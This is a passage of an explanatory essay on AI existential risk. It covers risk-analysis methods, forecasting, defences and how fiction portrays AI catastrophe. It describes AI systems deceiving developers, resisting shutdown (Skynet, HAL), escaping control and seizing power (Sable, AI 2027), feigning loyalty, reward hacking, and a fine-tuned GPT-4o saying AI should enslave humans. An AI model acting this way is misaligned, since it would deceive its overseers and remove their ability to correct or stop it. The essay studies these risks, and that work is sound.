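People may also misjudge how much time they have. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Workers would earn the most just before they lost their bargaining power. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so the best time to act may come before most people see a reason to act.

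A gradual failure can also be quick. Christiano told readers of his post that the period in which people lose the ability to steer society might look quite brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year or so passing before an open takeover by robots.

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting a loss of human influence early by tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take it back. Institutions could test that by temporarily making decisions without AI. For example, a hospital could have its doctors choose every treatment themselves for one week a year to find out whether they still knew how to.

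## How researchers search for failures they have not imagined

A hospital would test whether its doctors can still manage without AI only if somebody had already thought that they might not. Researchers have several methods for thinking of such dangers systematically. To compare them, suppose a company uses AI to design a memory-improving treatment for healthy people and hopes to sell it to millions.

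### Grids with empty cells

A taxonomy sorts failures by features such as who causes them. If the features form a grid, an analyst can look for empty cells and ask what failures would belong there. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort the risks people create by how many people it takes to cause them and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. The table applies their grid to the memory treatment.

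| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee it but do not intend it | People intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people cause it | The virus that carries the treatment starts to spread from person to person | A factory with known safety problems ships a contaminated batch | An employee tampers with the formula |
| Many people cause it | Millions take the treatment, and it damages their brains thirty years later | Everyone knows the side effects but takes it to keep up with colleagues | Countries at war give it to their weapons designers |

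Someone who had thought only about clinical trials would probably include the contaminated batch and the delayed brain damage, but might not fill in the cell about keeping up with colleagues. A trial would not reveal that failure, because it comes from competition between users.

Finer grids have more gaps than anyone could investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes AI catastrophes by seven features, including whether the harm is intentional and whether one agent or several cause it. Its categories allow 192 combinations, but the paper applies the categories to only six broad risks. Many of the remaining combinations may describe nothing plausible, so an analyst still has to judge which gaps matter.

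A taxonomy can also expose gaps in testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Of these, 170 test for well-understood dangers, and 33 test for dangers that researchers expect but do not yet understand. Five cover problems that other specialists have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody has predicted. Those two suggest that such searches can succeed, since work of this kind has revealed groups of AI agents following one another like a herd.

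A grid does not help analysts notice a feature that nobody thought to include in it. The grid in the table sorts failures by who causes them and what those people know, so an analyst could fill every cell without asking whether the treatment might change what its users want.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Causes are joined by AND gates, where every cause below must occur, or OR gates, where one is enough. In this example, the bad outcome is that a million people take a harmful treatment before anyone stops it.

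```
A million people take a harmful treatment
└─ AND
   ├─ The treatment is harmful
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ The AI's design has a flaw          2%
   │     └─ The factory introduces a fault      1%
   ├─ Clinical trials miss the harm            10%
   └─ Monitoring after sale misses the harm    10%
```

If all four causes are independent, the calculation is

P(treatment is harmful) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298

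P(bad outcome) = 0.0298 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0003

The result is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. Two ordinary mistakes could make it far too low.

The analyst might have missed a branch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the treatment is dangerous when taken with a common sleeping pill, and the trials exclude anyone who takes that pill. If it is dangerous, the trials are certain to miss the danger, and only the monitoring can catch it.

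The safeguards might also share a weakness. If the trials and the monitoring use the same list of symptoms, the monitoring may miss every harm that the trials missed, making its failure rate for those harms 100% rather than 10%.

| Version of the tree | Probability of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| As drawn | 0.03% |
| With the missing branch added | 0.5% |
| With the shared weakness | 0.3% |
| With both | 5% |

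Together, the two mistakes made the original estimate too low by a factor of almost 180, although every number in the original tree was correct. An analyst can also make an estimate too high by forgetting a safeguard.

An event tree runs forward from a trigger. Suppose a million people have already taken the harmful treatment. There may be an 80% chance that the harm ends when they stop taking it. If it doesn't, there may be a 50% chance that doctors can repair the damage. That leaves a 10% chance of permanent harm. Drawing the tree also raises the question of whether people would agree to stop, which the fault tree did not raise.

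Joining the two trees at the same event gives a diagram that engineers call a bow-tie. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues sketch one for the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. Possible causes of that loss, such as an AI that deceives its developers, are on the left, and consequences, such as the AI acquiring new resources, are on the right. The barriers include tests before the event and an internationally coordinated shutdown after it. They also describe fault trees, without probabilities, that Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

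Both methods come from engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The methods suit reactors because engineers can list most of the ways the parts fail. Jackson and colleagues think they suit AI much less well without significant changes, because language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

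Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one failure can depend on whether another has occurred. These networks can account for a shared weakness once somebody has noticed it, but they cannot reveal a failure that nobody has thought to include. A fault tree of a superintelligence is therefore more useful for showing what an argument assumes than for estimating a probability.

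### Historical precedents and written scenarios

Analysts can use history to find branches they would not have invented. Builders and manufacturers used asbestos widely before people realised it caused disease, which is a reason to follow the memory treatment's users for decades. Opioid painkillers led to an epidemic of addiction, which is a reason to find out whether users can stop the treatment.

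Precedents can also show how separate problems combine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to this one, leaving it too congested for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. An analyst who studied terrorism and runway safety separately could easily have missed this combination.

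Writers on superintelligence often cite Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca Empire with a few hundred men by capturing its emperor and exploiting a civil war. The example shows that a small force can defeat a large, divided society, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Estimating that probability from history requires counting failed expeditions too, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 men survived.

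The past is also a poor guide to the worst that could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

Researchers go beyond precedent by writing scenarios that describe how one event would lead to another. Touzet and colleagues want each scenario to name the source of danger, the conditions it needs, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards could work or fail, and the final harm. A scenario for the memory treatment might begin with employers favouring applicants who have had it. Within five years, most students take it. Users then find that they cannot forget humiliations and bereavements. The company sells them a second drug to dull these memories, but the drug also weakens their sense of guilt. A regulator could have prevented this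 by requiring a ten-year trial, but it had approved the treatment based on memory tests.

The story includes a harm, the inability to forget, that did not appear in the grid or the trees. But vivid details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening.

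### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose that institutions routinely produce such scenarios and have other people estimate how likely they are and how much harm they would do. They sort catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to turn as many unknown events as possible into imagined ones.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and that the wind carries the material about ten kilometres. The insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened. The proposal for AI has six steps:

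1. An agency writes a detailed scenario in which AI contributes to a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period, and how large the losses would be.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figures.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the process starts again.

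In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people travel in the contaminated carriages. If λ is the expected number of such attacks per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected annual loss is

λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect one attack every 200 years and a loss of $20 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the kinds of attack that have already happened cost $50 million a year on average, the total is $150 million, and an analyst who looked only at the past would report a third of it. That analyst might have thought of the subway attack anyway. If the chance of this is π, the average shortfall is

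(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With π at 20%, it comes to $80 million a year.

A useful scenario also includes at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, the authorities could monitor AI systems for suspicious requests and check laboratories for the necessary materials.

Carpenter and colleagues insist on keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, because people who have spent weeks on a terrifying story may come to believe it. An experienced underwriter can judge that the events in the story are almost impossible, so the process can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

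The case for the proposal is partly circular, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the unimaginative analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimates and assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. That assumption has some basis for a car bomb, since underwriters know what buildings cost and have seen other explosions, but they have no comparable experience of superintelligence. Human extinction also has no meaningful insured loss. If the agency entered it as infinite, that one scenario would outweigh everything else however unlikely it was, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against such naive rules. For existential risks, the underwriters' scenarios are likely to be more useful than their loss estimates.

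Publishing failure scenarios could also help terrorists, and a misaligned AI might use them to choose actions that people had not imagined and so were not watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but then fewer people could check or prepare for them.

### A failure that surprised experts

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that few researchers had expected. They took GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected by the team, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never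 did. On a broader set of questions, the retrained model gave them about 6% of the time.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The models may have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that secretly harmed its users.

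Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. This is good evidence that specialists can miss an important failure in systems they study every day. It doesn't show how often they do, because an expected result would have attracted much less attention.

An analogy with genetics might have helped researchers foresee this. Geneticists expect a gene that affects one trait to affect others, and anyone who had asked whether training works the same way would have had a reason to test the model on unrelated questions. The experiment also required few resources. Researchers can look for similar surprises by changing one thing about a system and testing it widely, as long as the system is too weak to do serious damage.

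### How accurate forecasts have been

Once people have imagined an event, they still have to judge how likely it is and when it might happen. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such judgments in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term forecasts) made forecasts, debated them in teams, and tried to change each other's minds.

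| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate did little to close the gap. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts whose dates had passed. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had overestimated progress in some climate technologies.

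The check did not settle which group was right about extinction, because people with better short-term records were not clearly more or less worried. The tournament also asked only about events its organisers had thought of. But the error about AI still matters for unforeseen failures, because a capability that arrives earlier than expected leaves less time to discover how it might go wrong.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has several times revised its forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

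A forecaster's willingness to revise dates is a good sign, but repeated revisions show how uncertain the earlier dates were, and the new ones could be wrong too. If forecasters all rely on the same estimate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as two safeguards with a shared weakness protect less than they seem to.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Some failures will escape every method of search, so people also need defences that work without knowing the cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. The probability that a hazard causes extinction is

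p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of these probabilities also halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times with a given amount of money. Since the cheapest improvements in each layer run out, a large budget should usually cover all three layers.

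The later layers are especially useful against unknown hazards. To prevent a disaster, people generally need some idea of what might cause it, although laboratories can adopt general safety rules and regularly look for new risks. Responding requires less advance knowledge of the cause. Health authorities that track unexplained illnesses might notice the memory treatment's side effects even if nobody had predicted them. Resilience requires the least, since stored food is useful whether a volcano, a nuclear war or something unheard of has ruined the harvest.

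*No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued international trade and cooperation. Isolation, for example, protects a country against a pandemic but makes it harder to import medicines afterwards.

The layers may also fail together because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. The formula allows for this, since g and e are probabilities given that the earlier layers have failed, but someone who estimates each layer separately will still miss it, as in the fault tree. *Extinction of the human species* describes a more encouraging connection, in which a civilisation that deals well with known catastrophes would have more resources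 and better institutions for coping with an extinction-level threat.

### An adversary that plans around the defences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their scheme to an AI that improves itself unexpectedly and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. They call this an agency risk because someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody. People on a remote island would escape a virus if nobody carried it there, but a hostile superintelligence could look for the island and anticipate any plan to survive there.

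The table uses invented figures to show what this does to the three layers.

| Hazard | Catastrophe (c) | Becomes global (g) | Leads to extinction (e) | Extinction overall (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown disease | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |

The two hazards are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but the superintelligence is 810 times as likely to cause extinction. If shelters reduced its e from 90% to 80%, the overall risk would fall only from 8.1% to 7.2%, whereas halving c would cut it to about 4%. Most of the effort against this hazard should therefore go into prevention, according to the rule of looking for the easiest probability to halve.

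Resilience is still worthwhile against weaker AI systems. Backup power and paper records would help a country recover from an AI-driven cyberattack, and stocks of medicine would help if a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen. These preparations might also slow down a more capable system that still depended on human workers. But they may help very little against a system that can read about them and find ways to defeat them.

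The three-layer scheme covers only extinction. Shelters and food stores would not help people who had lost control of their governments or enhanced themselves into a condition they could no longer judge. The equivalent protection against those failures is to maintain alternatives, such as doctors who can work without AI and communities that have not taken the enhancement treatment.

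## How popular accounts differ from the scholarship

Most people learn about these dangers from films, novels and news reports. These cover many of the same hazards as the research, but the cause of the harm and the course of events are usually different, and the ending is usually happier. People who expect the kind of failure they have seen on screen may not recognise another kind when it begins.

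### Machines that turn on their makers

In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its robots hunt the survivors for years, until a human resistance defeats it.

Sienicki and Sienicki object that stories in which a machine becomes conscious and turns against its creators make unnecessary assumptions, because a system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. How much harm it can do depends on its abilities, what people allow it to do, and the safeguards around it. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, report that many people who study AI risk think the most realistic concern is that a very competent machine might be indifferent to humans.

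Skynet, the machine in the Terminator films, is closer to the scholarship than its reputation suggests. In Terminator 2 (1991), its operators try to switch it off, and it fights back to survive. Researchers also expect a machine with almost any goal to have a reason to avoid being switched off. But the film has Skynet become self-aware first, which is misleading because it implies that a machine without an inner life would be safe.

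*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has a better account of motive. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the trouble starts from conflicting instructions rather than hatred. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage.

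Films and scholars disagree more sharply about how events would unfold. In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Bostrom considered the idea that humanity will die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability. He noted that the idea was common in the mass media and had defenders in print, but he thought the probability extremely small. He gave no reason, though an obvious one is that robots no cleverer than people would have to defeat billions of opponents who already controlled the factories and the weapons. A far more capable machine would have little reason to fight in the open. In the scholarly scenarios, the machine cooperates until it is sure of winning, or people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Bostrom's judgement is less secure if armies have already put robots in charge of their weapons, because humans and robots would then not start out as separate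 sides.

Popular accounts also end differently. Bostrom noticed a bias in fiction towards happy endings, with exceptions such as Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so a story in which heroes rebuild the world does not depict one. Earlier novelists were more willing to leave nobody to rebuild it. Beard and Torres trace a genre about "the last man" to an 1805 novel by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, in which infertility gradually empties the Earth. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) kills off everyone but the narrator, mostly by plague. Fiction can evidently describe a slow and final loss, though expensive films seldom do.

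### Mutants, tyrants and contented citizens

Popular stories about enhancement tend to give one person a spectacular power. In the *X-Men* films, a single mutation can let someone read minds or bend metal. Intelligence and most other traits people might want to enhance depend on many genes, so a single mutation is unlikely to improve them much.

In popular stories, the enhanced person is often a tyrant. Khan, the villain of *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982), is a genetically engineered man who once ruled a quarter of the Earth. In the 1967 television episode that introduced him, Mr Spock explains that "superior ability breeds superior ambition". He is claiming a form of pleiotropy, in which whatever raises ability also raises the desire to dominate. Nobody has shown that this is true of people, but scholars take related fears seriously. Persson and Savulescu worry that people's abilities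 could improve faster than their motives, and Agar worries that enhanced people could tyrannise the rest.

Scholars also worry about dangers that involve no villain like Khan, the genetically enhanced tyrant in Star Trek. A gene that protects people when they are young could harm them when they are old. Copied minds could drive out minds that spend time on hobbies. People could also lose something and no longer miss it, so they would not complain.

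Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) does tell such a story. Its world government grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes, trains them to like their place and gives them a drug for any remaining sadness. Most of them are content, and they have no families, little art and no wish for either. Bostrom cites the novel as a well-known example of a crunch because its government has permanently stopped progress. The novel describes Agar's worry equally well, though he published it almost eighty years later.

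Some fiction is also ahead of the scholarship in how it treats the boundary between people and machines. In his essay for the IEET, Fuller complained that Bostrom's scenario depends on a sharp division between the two, and asked where the cyborgs were. He wrote that science fiction had moved on from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers revolt, to the novels of William Gibson, where human and computer lives blend. Fuller thinks the main danger is that people come to want whatever future they think most likely, because wanting it makes them feel secure. His complaint about the sharp division is fair for the paperclip machine, but less so for Bostrom's work as a whole, which discusses uploads at length.

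### The good-story bias

Bostrom suggested in 2002 that entertainment might distort people's sense of what is realistic, since much of what they hear about the future comes from fiction. If familiar scenarios seem more plausible, people will overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories, a tendency he called the good-story bias. He gave the example of humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. This might be much more likely than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, but films rarely show it because it would be no fun to watch.

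A small model shows how strong the effect could be. Let p be the probability of a scenario and s a measure of how well it works as a story, and suppose that the number of films about it is proportional to p × s. Give a robot war a probability of 1% and a story value of 50, and give an unnoticed loss of control a probability of 10% and a story value of 1. Then

films about war : films about unnoticed loss = (0.01 × 50) : (0.10 × 1) = 5 : 1

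If filmmakers favored the war over the unnoticed loss by a factor of fifty, audiences would see five times as many films about the war even though the loss was ten times as likely. A viewer who knew that factor could divide it out. As a rough version of this correction, Bostrom recommends raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He adds that this might increase the estimated total risk as well as redistribute it.

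The correction has limits. Nobody knows the value of s, and if writers ignore probability, the number of films about a scenario is no evidence of how likely it is, so films should be ignored altogether. Nor is a scenario more likely because it is dull, since most dull hypotheses are also false. Bostrom himself called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned against applying results about personal risks to existential ones.

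The same suspicion applies to the paperclip maximiser, which *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, names as his most famous idea. It has no hero or battle, so it would make a poor film, but it makes an excellent anecdote. It starts with a dull office object and reaches an absurd conclusion, and anyone can retell it in a sentence. Schuster and Woods call it "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips.

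The goal in the paperclip example is arbitrary on purpose, so questioning the choice of paperclips misses the point. The argument is supposed to work for any open-ended goal, and paperclips make it obvious that the machine's designers wanted nothing sinister. But the audience may not notice that the example also assumes there is only one machine, that it has one fixed goal, and that it becomes unstoppable.

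The danger that lacks these features has been far less famous. The same 2002 paper contained an eleven-step argument that competition might gradually eliminate everything people value. Bostrom called the argument conceptually more complicated than nearly all the other risks, and something like "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". It produced no public image comparable to the paperclip machine. In 2024, Kasirzadeh was still arguing that most writers had neglected slow, accumulating harm.

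If the good-story bias affects scholars too, it would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that scholars are biased. Researchers may have written more about sudden takeovers because they considered them more likely or more urgent, and an example can become famous without changing anyone's estimate of a probability.

### What fiction and news do to belief

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, the hope for a very long life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope for power over others goes with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners.

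*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports an online survey of how far the British public shared these ideas. The sample was 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each hope and fear. For each one, they said whether they had come across it before, and rated on ten-point scales how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. The table gives the results for the four fears, counting only answers in the top three or bottom three points of each scale.

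| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| People prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Enhancement makes people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

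The fear about enhancement was the least familiar of all eight ideas, and the fewest people thought it likely. Across the four rows of the table, more people thought the more familiar ideas were likely, as the good-story bias would predict. But four rows are not many, and the same pattern would appear if people mostly heard about things that really were likely.

For the second row, people read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". That sentence does not mention hatred, consciousness or fighting, so the row does not measure belief in a robot war. Many researchers would agree with the sentence.

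A question that people answered in their own words gives better evidence of fiction's influence. Of the 622 who described AI as they would to a friend, 25% mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues think films encourage this, and that it may lead people to worry about robots with guns when they should worry about biased algorithms. But only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to show whether fiction shapes belief.

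In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since people who already distrust machines may choose to watch such films.

Official documents also refer to fiction. Dihal points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device. Many of Asimov's plots depend on robots that obey the laws and still cause trouble, so an engineer who used them as a design would be misreading the stories.

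In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three preregistered experiments that tested whether news about AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as critics of existential-risk research often say. They randomly assigned more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

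Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. However, participants read a few headlines once, whereas real coverage continues for years. The experiments also measured only how worried people said they were, and a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget might still have to choose between the two subjects.

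Fear for human survival is now common. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that 36% of the British public believed the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73% of Americans in a September poll by Quinnipiac University were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The figures do not show a trend, because the countries and questions differ, and it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about a threat than to believe in it. Neither question covered how people thought the threat would come about, so someone thinking of Skynet and someone who had read Bostrom would give the same answer.

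### Two stories by researchers

Some recent works fall between fiction and scholarship. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and they illustrate this with a story in the middle part of the book. A company called Galvanic uses an enormous number of processors to run its new AI, Sable, on hard mathematical problems. Sable realises that it wants things its makers would not allow, copies itself out of the company's control, and earns and steals money. It spreads a disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment, and eventually it no longer needs humans.

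The story follows the scholarship on motive, course and ending. Sable isn't angry, nobody fights a war with it, and nobody recovers. The simplifications are that one company makes one sudden leap, no rival system is strong enough to interfere, and no earlier failure gives a useful warning. Gradualists disagree with the book on exactly these points, so the story illustrates the book's argument but isn't evidence for it.

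Sable can also do only what two people could think of. A hole in its plan therefore does not refute the argument, and readers learn little about how likely the plan is from how much it frightens them.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called its argument urgent but "not well developed", and linked the parables that open its chapters to Yudkowsky's past as a fan fiction writer. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk* and knows the field well, objected more specifically that the argument depends on a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, which the book does little to defend. The story also assumes this rapid rise.

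*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over its research while a Chinese rival stays close behind. The story splits when the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI pretends to be loyal, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

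Behind the narrative were forecasts of computing power, AI abilities and research speed, which specialists could check. A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model for the arrival date and found that much of the result came from an assumption. In one version, the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time for all later progress is

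4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In the model, the task length becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at an hour or a millisecond, so the data on current systems made surprisingly little difference to the forecast. The AI Futures Project later replaced the model.

The criticism was sound, but a weak model can still give a date that turns out about right. When *AI 2027* appeared, most of its authors gave less than even odds that its events would happen so soon. In the project's latest update, from November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. The later steps of the story remain untested. The story also uses one leading company to represent the whole industry and reduces many possible decisions to a single choice between two paths.

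*AI 2027* reached far more people than its technical appendices did. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* notes that the US Vice President says he read it, and complains that people in AI keep letting fiction influence them. The two successors it lists are *Europe 2031*, by eight researchers, think-tank staff and investors, and Citrini Research's story about mass unemployment among office workers, which caused share prices to dip. Any investors who sold because of that story were treating a scenario as a forecast.

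### Whether the scholarship is itself science fiction

Critics say that popular accounts and the scholarship differ less than scholars admit. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction has made certain ideas about AI seem established whether or not they are valid. In Grba's view, fiction can provide metaphors and thought experiments but not forecasts, because its authors write to entertain. Grba finds the same weakness in existential-risk studies, where predictions can't be checked against anything because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and a superintelligence would be unprecedented. Grba adds that Bostrom describes how an existing superintelligence might take over the world but does not explain how one would come to exist.

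The historical part of this charge is true. Beard and Torres credit the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler, and say that early reading of such literature strongly influenced many scholars in the field. According to an essay in Arc, Vernor Vinge popularised the name "Singularity" for the moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, and in 2000 he founded an institute to bring it about. He later changed his mind about whether it would be good for people, so although fiction helped to give him the idea, it did not determine what he concluded from it.

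The charge about rigour also has support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate with many bold claims, often unsubstantiated. They mention models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophe. Schuster and Woods think writers on existential risk have never properly explained the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one. This is a problem for thought experiments, because a reader who can picture an event may take that as evidence that it could happen.

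Other parts of Grba's case are weaker. Grba sees no reason to believe that software with a predefined goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but this doesn't address Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which treats power only as a means. Grba also points out that large AI companies gain from talk of existential danger, because they can argue that only well-regulated firms like themselves should be licensed to build the most powerful systems. That is a good reason to examine the companies' proposals carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

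An idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, either. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. But people remember Wells because he was right, and have forgotten hundreds of stories about inventions that never worked. The bomb was credible because others could test the physics behind it.

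Defenders of scenarios mostly make limited claims for them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods that range from fiction to exercises in which specialists and members of the public work through possible futures together. Avin concludes that none of them can reliably predict what AI will do, but that they can reduce the number of surprises. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) describes a similar use for fiction in public debate. A story sets out a fear in enough detail for people to dismiss it if it is unfounded, or take it seriously if it is strange but reasonable.

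On this view, a scenario is a list of steps, and each step needs its own evidence. Reward hacking in current systems supports the step in Sable's story where a machine pursues something its makers did not intend, but not the step where the machine designs a disease. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step throughout their analysis. The defence works for scholars who follow this rule, but not for anyone who infers a probability directly from a detailed story.

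In The Good Robot interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Schuster and Woods credit Bostrom's field with creativity. They don't want researchers to stop imagining futures, but they ask them to pay more attention to the past. They cite the Indigenous scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples have been living through the end of their own worlds for centuries. Writers on superintelligence do use colonial history, but usually to explain how a few hundred Spaniards could defeat an empire. The experience of the defeated people's descendants is also evidence of how a population lives on after losing control of its future, and what it manages to keep.
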